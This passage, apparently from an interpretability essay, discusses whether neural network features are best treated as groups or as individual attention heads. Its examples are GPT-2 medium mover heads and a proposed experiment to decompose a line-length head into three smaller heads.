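The group view is right about the two numbers that store three topics, because neither number has a function of its own. It does not fit the mover heads in GPT-2 medium, each of which copies what it attends to whether or not the others do. Treating the unit as a hypothesis handles both cases and often suggests an experiment. For the line-length head, Luger and colleagues propose looking for the weights of three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether their combined output matches the original head's. If it does, the three smaller heads would be better units than the one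 the engineers defined.
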